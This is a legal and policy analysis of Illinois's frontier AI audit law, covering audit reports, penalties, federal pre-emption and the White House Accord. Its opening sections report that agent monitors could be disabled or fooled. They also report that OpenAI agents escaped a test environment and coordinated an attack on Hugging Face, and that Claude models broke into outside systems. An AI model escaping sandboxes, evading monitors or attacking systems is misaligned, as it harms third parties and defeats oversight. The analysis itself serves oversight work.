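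In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors the company's agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first "embedded assessment" of a frontier developer, in which outsiders get access like that of employees. The researcher found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic, including one that METR thought would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

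An Illinois auditor would need similar specialist help if a framework promised that monitoring would catch a certain kind of behaviour, or if the developer publicly claimed that it did. If the framework promised only to monitor agents, the auditor would just need to read the policy and see the software running.

Access was more limited in the review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Charnock and colleagues, the reviewers could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had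 so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They obtained a fuller set of transcripts after asking, and established that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

An Illinois developer could not limit its auditor to one week of July, because Section 10 sets the scope of the audit. But the auditor is entitled only to the information needed to check compliance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour. Such a search would help explain why the agents attacked, but a compliance auditor would rarely need one to determine whether OpenAI had followed its incident response plan.

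METR and Redwood also spent three weeks reviewing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, with access to code, documents and about a dozen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they found vulnerabilities. It adds that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this claim. Because the Illinois audit is annual, the next auditor could test such a claim if the monitoring was part of the developer's framework.

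## The audit report, its publication and the penalties

The developer must publish the auditor's report, with any redactions the Act allows, and send the redacted version to the state. The Attorney General can sue over some of the failures the auditor finds, but the maximum penalties are tiny compared with the leading developers' revenue.

### What the report must contain

The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires seven things:

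1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for improving compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to be responsible and given them enough power;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
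5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the method of the audit and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act does not define "substantially complied". A developer could presumably have one or two material deviations and still comply substantially. The auditor does not have to give a single verdict and could assess each duty separately. It might find, for example, that a developer complied fully with the rules on transparency reports but not with its own safety framework. Separate findings would be more useful to readers, since the duties in Section 10 range from listing a model's languages to controlling catastrophic risks.

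The second item begins with "material deviations" but then requires an explanation of "any deviation". This more likely means any material deviation, because the auditor doesn't have to describe the others, though Levi and colleagues take it to mean every deviation. The rationale is the developer's reason for departing from the rule, which helps readers distinguish a company that skipped a step on purpose during an emergency from one that forgot. The recommendations are about how to comply better, so the auditor doesn't have to suggest a stricter safety threshold.

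The Act doesn't define "internal controls" either, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. The same item refers to senior staff responsible for "such implementation" without mentioning any implementation earlier. DLA Piper thinks this means implementing the safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives examples of what an auditor might look for, including a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, and a procedure for escalating serious incidents to senior managers.

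An auditor can easily confirm that a company has a chief safety officer, but it is harder to tell whether that person has any power. One way is to look at what happened when the officer objected to a release. If the officer objected to three releases and the company went ahead with all three unchanged, the officer probably has little power.

Even if the auditor finds no deviations, it must assess the company's controls. It can therefore use the assessment to criticise a company that has kept all its promises so far but has no reliable way to keep doing so.

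The list of people lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest that the auditor failed to disclose. The Attorney General could also use it to decide whom to call as witnesses. The signature ties one person's reputation to the results.

### An invented finding

The following entry is fictional, as are the company and its framework:

> *Finding 3 (material deviation).* Section 6.2 of Example AI's framework requires its safety committee to review the biological-risk results for each new frontier model before more than 500 employees can use it. Example AI introduced four such models in 2028. The committee reviewed three in time. It reviewed the fourth on 9 September, 24 days after access passed 500 employees, and by then 2,300 had access. The engineer who widened access followed an outdated checklist, and the access system does not check for the committee's approval. Example AI says the committee's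 chair was on leave and nobody could act for her. The audit team read the minutes for all four models and the full access log, but could not interview the engineer, who has left the company. Example AI should make the system enforce the 500-employee limit until the committee has approved the model, and should appoint a deputy chair.

A reader can compare the promise with what happened and see the evidence for the finding. The next auditor can check whether the company has fixed the access system. The fix matters more than the 24 days, because the same fault could affect every later model.

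If the auditor wrote only that "one review was not completed in line with internal timelines, and management has since strengthened the process", readers of this entry could not tell whether the delay lasted an hour or six months, or how many people used the model in the meantime.

Vague wording in the framework would do even more damage. Suppose Example AI had promised a review "at an appropriate stage of internal use". The committee did review all four models, so the auditor would probably have no deviation to report, even though the company had behaved the same way. The auditor could still mention the access system when assessing internal controls, but would have no clear rule to measure it against.

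### Publication and redaction

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and the redacted report conspicuously on its website. It must also send the redacted report to the Agency and the Attorney General, whether or not they ask for it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) mentions publishing only the summary and says the state gets a copy "upon request", which leaves out much of the duty.

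The 30 days presumably begin with the final report, so a developer could delay publication by disputing a draft for three months and still meet the deadline. The Act also doesn't specify how long the report must stay online.

The developer can write the summary. The developer has some reason to be accurate, because anyone can compare the summary with the report, and the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. If Example AI falsely said its audit had found "full compliance", the Attorney General could sue over that claim. A summary that merely listed the favourable findings first would be harder to challenge.

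As with its other published documents, the developer may redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Security protocols during the audit can also protect "confidential business information", so a developer may be unable to redact a fact that it can make the auditor keep confidential. For example, it might want to hide the size of its safety team, but that number would rarely be a trade secret.

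In the invented finding, Example AI could probably redact the sentence about the access system until it had fixed the fault, since an intruder might exploit it. It would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely could, perhaps with a note such as "One sentence about a security weakness under repair has been removed." It could not redact the figures of 24 days and 2,300 employees just because they were embarrassing.

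No outsider has to approve the redactions before publication. The Act allows only "necessary" redactions. DLA Piper says developers have discretion over them, but a court could disagree with the developer about what was necessary. The auditor finishes the report before the developer redacts it, so the next year's auditor would be the first outsider with a duty to check the redactions. The audit contract could let the original auditor comment sooner, for instance in a sentence on whether the redactions hide anything important to the conclusions.

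The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has "a frontier model" in deployment, plus five years. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads this as the "relevant" frontier model. Suppose that by the end of 2031 a developer has retired every model its 2028 audit covered, but it offers newer frontier models until the end of 2040. It could destroy the report after 2036 on Wilson Sonsini's reading, but only after 2045 on the literal reading. The literal reading fits better because the audit is about the company and there may be no single relevant model. The Act sets no retention period for the auditor's own notes and work papers.

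### Whether the state can see the full report

The state automatically receives the redacted report. A separate clause requires the developer to give the Agency and the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions, upon request", which, read literally, gives them almost nothing new. But the Act also exempts "any unredacted version" of the report that either office holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected that the state might have one.

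One of two possible readings is that the clause on requests allows fewer redactions than the public version has. A redaction must be necessary to protect something, and a passage that would be dangerous to publish might be safe to share with the Agency. The Agency prepares the state for disasters, so it could have a good reason to read a passage that the developer removed for public safety. Under this reading, the developer would have to justify each redaction again for the state.

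The better reading is that the state has no right to the full report on request, and that the exemption covers copies it gets in other ways, such as from a developer voluntarily or through an Attorney General's investigation. The Act exempts the auditor's work papers "to the extent such materials come into the possession of" the state, which suggests that the drafters had such cases in mind. An exemption from disclosure doesn't create a right to obtain a document, and legislators narrowed the state's access during drafting. DLA Piper also finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted report.

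### What the Attorney General can demand

Besides SB 315 itself, the Attorney General can rely on Illinois's *Attorney General Act*, which requires the office to investigate alleged violations of the laws it must enforce. Those laws should include SB 315. The clause does not mention subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testify), but another part of the same act expressly allows them in investigations of underpaid or endangered workers. A developer could argue that legislators grant this power expressly when they intend to, and that they did not do so for AI audits.

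The state's Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act gives the Attorney General much stronger tools. The Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 505/3* allows the Attorney General to demand a sworn written statement, question people under oath and examine any record considered necessary. The next section of the Act allows subpoenas to "any person", according to the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2518* (2025), a bill to amend the Act. That would include the auditor, who may have kept an unredacted report and work papers.

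These powers are for investigating consumer fraud, not violations of SB 315 as such. A violation of some Illinois laws automatically counts as consumer fraud, but SB 315 has no such provision, so the Attorney General would need to suspect a deceptive business practice. If Example AI had advertised that its safety committee reviewed every model before wide internal use, the late review would make that advertisement look false. Without the advertisement, the Attorney General could argue that the published framework was misleading, but the company would have a stronger case that the matter had little to do with consumers.

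The threshold for starting an investigation is low. In *People v. DiCosola* (2015), a man who sold DVDs, seminars and private consultations had ignored an investigative subpoena and argued that the investigation was a fishing expedition. The Appellate Court of Illinois held that the Attorney General did not need probable cause, because the investigation was meant to find out whether the man had broken the law.

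The court considered whether the law authorising the subpoena was constitutional, whether the investigation fell within that law, whether the demand was reasonable and whether the information was relevant. A developer's best argument would probably be that an AI safety audit fell outside the consumer fraud law. It would have more trouble arguing that its audit report was irrelevant to whether it had misled people about safety.

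Defying a subpoena can have much more severe consequences than the penalties in the AI law. In one case, a court upheld an order that barred a man from his line of business in Illinois until he complied. Attorney General Raoul sought a similar order against an electricity seller in March 2023, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Illinois AG Proves Its Risky Business to Defy an Investigative Subpoena* (2023). A large developer would probably hand over an audit report rather than risk a ban on selling its models in a state of more than 12 million people.

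The Attorney General could also sue under the AI law and then request the full report through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must produce relevant documents. A judge could keep the full report confidential. The redacted report might contain enough evidence to start the case, unless the developer had removed the important parts.

### What counts as a violation

Under Section 25 of the Act, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it makes a banned false statement or fails to publish or send a document that meets the Act's requirements, have the audit done, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework. Section 25 does not list an unfavorable audit report as grounds for a penalty.

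| What happens | Position under Section 25 |
|---|---|
| The developer never hires an auditor | A violation |
| The developer posts the report 45 days after receiving it | Very likely a violation |
| The developer blacks out whole pages without giving reasons | Very likely a violation, because the document does not meet the Act's requirements |
| The auditor finds that the developer skipped a test its framework required | Skipping the test is a violation, and the report is evidence of it |
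| The auditor calls the internal controls weak but finds no deviation | Not a violation in itself |
| The developer ignores the auditor's recommendations | Not a violation in itself |

A developer that skips its audit breaks the law, however good its safety work is. Completing the audit meets the duty even if the report is terrible, but the developer may be penalized for what the auditor found.

A favourable report doesn't protect a developer from penalties. The auditor needs to describe only material deviations from the framework, but Section 25 penalizes failures to comply with it without requiring them to be material. In theory the Attorney General could sue over a lapse that the auditor thought too small to mention, but the penalty depends on severity, so such a case would hardly be worth bringing.

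The report would not decide a lawsuit. A court could disagree with the auditor about what the framework required, and the developer could object that the report was hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of its contents. The Attorney General would probably want the auditor to testify, or would use the report to find the original records. In the invented case, the access log and the committee's minutes would prove the breach without the auditor's opinion.

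Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and the money goes into a fund of the Attorney General's office. The Act does not give private individuals the right to sue. Section 25 does not list retaliation against whistleblowers, but SB 315 amended the state's Whistleblower Act to protect employees who report violations. Section 25 applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that published no transparency report would face no penalty under it.

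### The size of the fines

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not explain how to count violations. If a developer released four models without a test that its framework required, the Attorney General could argue for four violations and a total of up to $10 million. The developer could reply that it had committed one continuing violation, with a maximum of $1 million. It is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a court judgment on an earlier one or only occur later. The Act sets a daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement but not for these violations, so a developer that went a year without an audit would probably have committed one violation rather than one for each day.

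For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of the total, or about two days' worth. For one with $20 billion, it is 0.015%. Anthropic's revenue is already above $20 billion. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter alone. At the third-quarter rate, $3 million is about 23 minutes of revenue.

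For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the Attorney General would have to prove 68 separate violations before the total penalties exceeded 1% of that revenue. A developer might save money by skipping its first audit, because the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit of about the right depth would cost $1 million or more. In the second year, the maximum could rise to $3 million, so skipping the audit might no longer save money, but either sum would be negligible for a company of this size.

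The Act does not expressly allow a court to stop a release or order a developer to repair its controls, so such an order would need another legal basis. The Act preserves remedies under other laws.

### Lawsuits and legal privilege

Lawyers who advise developers worry more about how others might use the report. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", because they describe unresolved risks and gaps between a company's policies and its practice. An Illinois report could help the attorneys general of California and New York, where developers must also follow published frameworks. If a developer used one framework for all three states, a published report that it had broken the framework would be evidence of a breach in each.

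Private litigants might also be able to use violations of the Act to support other claims, such as consumer protection claims, though Akerman considers this an open question. The Act preserves people's rights under existing law. Someone injured in a cyberattack on a hospital might sue the developer of the model involved for negligence and cite a finding that the developer had skipped a promised cybersecurity test. The injured person would still have to prove that skipping the test helped cause the harm, which could be very difficult.

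Shareholders are a more likely source of lawsuits, particularly now that Anthropic has filed to go public. If a listed developer told investors that it followed its safety framework and an auditor then reported serious departures from it, a fall in the share price could lead to a claim far larger than $3 million. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill was "all liability and no standards", according to Akerman. That complaint fits these other lawsuits much better than it fits the Act's own fines.

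Legal privilege offers developers only limited protection. It covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A report that the law requires a company to publish cannot be confidential. A trial audit that the company's lawyers commissioned in 2027 to advise on compliance would be more likely to qualify, but the underlying records would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read them.

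A developer that shows a lawyer's memo to the auditor also risks losing privilege, since disclosure to an outsider usually waives it. The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" and does not mention privilege. A developer could therefore refuse to hand over a memo on whether it had broken its framework. The auditor could usually work from the underlying logs and minutes instead, and could state in the report that the developer had withheld legal advice.

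### Publicity as the stronger incentive

Because the fines are small, the Act depends heavily on people reading the reports. Akerman compares the approach to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge it. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could ask why one had let 2,300 employees use a model before reviewing its biological risks. An insurer could charge more, and a legislator could ask the chief executive about it at a hearing. DLA Piper says disclosures under one state's law can have national effects because anyone can read them. It considers it uncertain how far the reports will affect companies that build products on the audited models.

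A developer can also benefit from publicity. Cooley lists greater confidence among customers and investors as a benefit of outside verification. A company that expects a good report has a reason to want a thorough audit, because customers will put little trust in a superficial one.

Publicity is probably the stronger incentive for companies of this size, but it could easily fail. If every auditor writes that the developer "substantially complied in all material respects" and gives few details, customers will soon stop reading. Comparisons between companies could also mislead them. A developer that made forty precise promises might have three deviations, while a competitor that made forty vague ones has none. A newspaper that ranked them by deviations would place the more careful company lower. Readers would have to compare the frameworks as well as the audit reports, which few customers will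 do without help from journalists or researchers.

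## Whether a federal audit could replace the Illinois one

Section 17 of the Act lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules if that standard is strict enough. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, but that promise almost certainly does not qualify. Congress could also override the Illinois law, which would end the Illinois audit even if no federal audit replaced it.

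### How Section 17 works

The Agency, after consulting the Attorney General, designates one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents on its website. A developer then declares to the Agency that it will comply with the Act by following one of them. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the Act "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet that standard after making the declaration violates Illinois law.

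The text from the Illinois General Assembly lists four conditions for the federal document:

1. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to those in the Act, or stricter.
2. It does not need to require incident reports to Illinois.
3. Its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act.
4. It must require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, with requirements substantially equivalent to those in the Act, or stricter.

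The audit condition is the hardest to meet, and it doesn't match the audit that Illinois requires. The federal audits must cover a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", but the Illinois audit covers Section 10, which leaves out the duty to report incidents. If the condition is read literally, Congress could copy the Illinois audit word for word and still not meet it. A federal audit might also meet the condition without checking whether a developer had protected its model weights or justified its redactions. The Agency could reject such a narrow audit as not "substantially equivalent", but a developer would have a fair argument that the audit covered everything the condition names.

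Suppose Congress required yearly audits and gave developers 48 hours to report an incident, and the Agency designated that law. A developer that declared it would follow the federal law would need one auditor instead of two. But if it reported an incident after 60 hours, it would miss the federal deadline and, because of its declaration, also violate the Illinois Act, even though the Illinois deadline is 72 hours. Akerman points out that Illinois might therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government had chosen not to enforce.

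The Attorney General might have trouble getting a penalty for the late report, though, because Section 25 lists the violations that carry penalties, and missing a federal standard is not among them. A developer that skipped the federal audit altogether could face a penalty. It would no longer count as complying with the Illinois audit requirement, and Section 25 penalises a failure to have that audit done.

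The words "to the extent" probably mean that a federal standard replaces only the Illinois duties it covers. If a federal law had no rules on whistleblowers, for example, a developer would still have to give its employees the Act's protections. The developer could argue that meeting the whole federal standard satisfies the whole Act, but under that reading a declaration would cancel protections that no federal rule had replaced.

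If the federal government later weakened its standard, the Agency would have to update its website. The Act gives developers no grace period in that case, so a company that had relied on a federal audit could immediately need an Illinois one.

### What the White House Accord contains

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

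- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
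- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The language about computer systems followed incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By then they must also announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they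 are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have to set the standards. An auditor could spend January learning how the company works, but could not test a control against a minimum standard that did not exist yet. The phrase "internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own, much as each developer will write its own safety framework in Illinois.

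It is unclear what kind of auditor the companies have promised to hire. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, which an accounting firm could do with some technical help. The December statement refers to monitoring "model safety", which sounds more like model evaluation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the Accord leaves these points undefined.

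### Whether the Accord could qualify

The Accord does not meet the condition on incident reporting, because none of its four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force has since told AI companies to report them. That instruction would help only if it were in a federal law, regulation or guidance document and set a standard roughly as strict as Illinois's 72-hour requirement.

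The Accord does not "require" an audit in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that had hired no auditor by 31 December would have broken its promise without breaking the law.

However, Section 17 allows the Agency to designate guidance documents, which usually aren't legally binding. If "require" always meant a legal duty, almost no guidance document could qualify, and there would have been little point in mentioning them. A more sensible reading is that a guidance document qualifies if it makes an audit a condition of following it. Many technical standards work this way, in that a company can ignore the standard but cannot claim to meet it without passing an audit. The developer's declaration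 would then make the guidance legally binding in Illinois, because skipping the audit would violate the Act.

On that reading, the Accord would fail to qualify because it lacks detail, not because it is voluntary. None of its four layers matches the Illinois rules on financial interests, fees and publication, and its auditor reports to the company's own board. It is also doubtful that a pledge signed by the president and six executives is a "guidance document".

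The administration could solve these problems by publishing detailed guidance on audits and incident reports, and the Accord leaves room for this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean Sacks considered the job done.

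### How the Accord's auditors could shape the Illinois audits

Even if the Accord can't replace the Illinois audit, companies may well hire their Accord auditors to do both. By January 2028 each company could have worked with its auditor for a year. Keeping the same firm would save the company from explaining everything to a new one, and the year's experience would help the firm show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires.

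The auditors' methods could spread in the same way, since Illinois audits must follow best practice and nobody has yet settled what that is. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If their auditors all used similar tests in 2027, an Illinois auditor could reasonably call those tests best practice. This would be an improvement if the tests were demanding, but if auditors only read policies and asked managers whether anyone follows them, Illinois would begin with a low standard that developers would have good reason to defend.

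Desai describes one method that auditors could borrow. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and a body called AIUC have combined SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's security and similar controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. An Illinois auditor could use such tests for the "detailed assessment" of internal controls that the Act requires. For instance, the auditor might have an agent try 50 times to reach an outside system without permission and count how often the control stopped it. The auditor would still have to examine transparency reports, redactions and false statements separately, because the Accord does not cover them.

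A developer that wants to use one firm for both jobs should check the Illinois rules before hiring, because a firm that owned shares in the developer could qualify under the Accord but not under the Act. Desai also warns about assessors reviewing controls they helped design, which neither the Accord nor the Act forbids.

Evaluators have asked for tougher conditions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared 11 days before the Accord. It covers evaluators who work inside AI companies and would exclude organisations that have other significant commercial business with those companies. A large consultancy that resells a developer's products would probably fail that test, though it might well be eligible in Illinois. The letter also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, all free to say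 publicly where they disagree, whereas the Accord and the Act each require only one auditor.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law when the two conflict or when Congress has chosen to exclude the states. Congress can pre-empt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if a statute gives it that power. Neither an executive order alone nor a voluntary accord can pre-empt state law.

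Trump has nevertheless used executive orders to put pressure on the states. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, said that a "patchwork" of state AI laws hampers innovation and directed federal agencies to work towards pre-emption. The administration has three main ways to pursue this:

- **Lawsuits.** The Department of Justice has an AI Litigation Task Force that looks for cases to join. The federal government joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect.
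- **Money.** Officials at the Department of Commerce have suggested withholding federal broadband funding from states that regulate AI.
- **Regulation.** The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state laws. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring noted that the FCC had yet to act, and doubted whether such a standard would survive a legal challenge without a clear grant of power from Congress.

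Even if an FCC standard survived, it might not end the Illinois audit. A rule about what developers report could override the duty to publish the audit report but leave in place the duty to hire an auditor and get the report. The Attorney General could then still act on the auditor's findings, but customers and journalists might never see them.

Trump's 2026 orders did not create a federal audit. His June order set up a voluntary review in which developers can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to approve or block a release. This review would not satisfy Section 17, because an agency testing a model is not an independent third party auditing a company. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’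 executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that when Trump signed the September order on terminology, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Congress has the clearest power to override Illinois, but its members disagree about using it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later the law firm Crowell & Moring considered federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term, and thought its prospects depended on members settling their dispute over pre-emption.

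In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include outside testing of frontier models. Testing alone would not meet the audit condition in Section 17, because the federal rule must also require audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. Developers could therefore still need an Illinois audit even if a federal law did more than Illinois to find dangerous models.

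### The constitutional arguments

Opponents could also challenge the Illinois law without relying on any federal AI law. Shortly before Pritzker signed it, Akerman expected opponents to make three arguments and thought the law would probably survive all of them. Akerman did not expect courts to engage seriously with the law before mid-to-late 2027.

One argument is that Illinois would violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". They have been stricter when a state makes companies reveal opinions on contentious subjects, as California did when it required social media companies to explain their policies on hate speech. Akerman thinks the Illinois disclosures look factual. An incident's date plainly is, but an auditor's view that a company's safety chief has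 too little power is less so. A developer must publish that criticism even if it disagrees, which makes the audit report more vulnerable to this challenge than the Act's other disclosures.

A challenger could also argue that the Act is too vague because it does not define phrases such as "expert-level assistance" and "materially contribute". Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation than in criminal law, so this argument would be hard to win.

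The remaining argument is that Illinois burdens trade between states, because a developer can't easily run one safety programme for Illinois and another for everywhere else. The Supreme Court has urged "extreme caution" before striking down state laws on this ground if they don't discriminate against other states. Illinois can also point to Section 17 as evidence that it is willing to accept an equivalent national rule.

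Political pressure may be a bigger threat than any of these arguments. Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law from the beginning, and the legislature was already backing away from it when xAI sued. Support in Illinois looks much firmer. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, Pritzker supported it enthusiastically, and two of the companies it regulates endorsed it.

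### The case for one national rule and the case for state rules

Even Didech, the bill's House sponsor, would prefer a national rule. "The states shouldn't be doing this," he said, according to Akerman. The same model is available in every state, and a catastrophe would extend beyond Illinois. The federal government also knows far more about biological weapons and foreign hackers than a state disaster agency does.

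Duplicate audits would be another problem if many states passed their own versions. Security would matter more than the fees, which would be minor for companies of this size, because ten different state audits could mean ten teams reading a developer's unredacted safety records. The current risk is small, since only Illinois requires an audit and the main state laws are otherwise similar enough for a company to run one compliance programme.

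The best argument for state rules is that no national rule exists. Didech said that Congress had not taken up the issue even as the technology developed rapidly, and that laws like his make federal action more likely. OpenAI seems to have a similar strategy. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's policy work now centres on getting a series of similar state laws passed.

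State enforcement also provides some protection if federal policy changes. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, and a federal audit requirement would achieve little if the government never penalised companies for ignoring it. Under Section 17, Illinois could at least declare such a company in breach. A federal law that excluded the states would remove this protection, unless Congress allowed state attorneys general to enforce that law.

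The Illinois audit would fare very differently under each outcome:

| What happens | Effect on the Illinois audit |
|---|---|
| The Accord stays voluntary and Congress does nothing | It begins on 1 January 2028 as planned |
| Congress requires an equivalent audit and leaves state laws alone | Developers can choose the federal audit once the Agency designates the law |
| Congress requires a weaker audit, or only model testing, and leaves state laws alone | It continues alongside the federal requirement |
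| Congress overrides state laws and creates its own audit | It ends, and the federal audit takes its place |
| Congress overrides state laws without creating an audit | It ends, and developers are left with voluntary audits |
| A court strikes down the audit requirement alone | It ends, but the rest of the Act probably survives |
| Illinois repeals the Act under federal pressure | It ends, along with the duty to follow a safety framework |

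Much would depend on how Congress worded a clause overriding state laws. A ban on state laws "regulating frontier AI models" would almost certainly cover the audit. A ban on state laws that conflict with federal ones might not, because a company can usually both obey a federal testing rule and hire the auditor Illinois requires. If Congress did override the audit, it might still leave general consumer protection laws in place, such as those Florida used to sue OpenAI in June 2026. The Illinois Attorney General could then pursue a developer for misleading the public about safety, but would have to find the evidence without an auditor's report.

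## How Illinois went further than California and New York

The Illinois Act shares most of its text with California's SB 53, from September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026. Legislators in both states had proposed an audit requirement, but neither final law includes one. Illinois kept its audit requirement, although eight days of redrafting in May 2026 changed who could carry out the audit and how much the state would learn from it.

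### The three laws compared

The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and SB 315 as published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, but exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges | Same as California |
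| Safety framework | Ten subjects, since 1 January 2026 | The same ten, "in detail", from 1 January 2027 | The same ten, from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life) | 72 hours (24 hours) | 72 hours (24 hours) |
| Internal-use reports | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York |
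| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

In each state, the Attorney General is either the only official who can sue for these penalties or the one named to do so. The biggest difference in practice is the incident deadlines. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March must report it to Illinois and New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March.

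New York has the most demanding wording on frameworks. There, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. Developers will probably publish one framework for all three states, so New York's wording could give the Illinois auditor more specific promises to check than Illinois law requires.

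Illinois is the last of the three states to require a framework. By January 2028, California law will have required the largest developers to follow a published framework for two years. The first Illinois auditors should therefore find working procedures and plenty of old records, even though the Illinois requirement will be new.

SB 315 is also less clear about when a company becomes a frontier developer. The California and New York laws cover a company that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power. Illinois legislators removed "intends to use" during drafting, so it is uncertain whether a company qualifies on the first day of a large training run.

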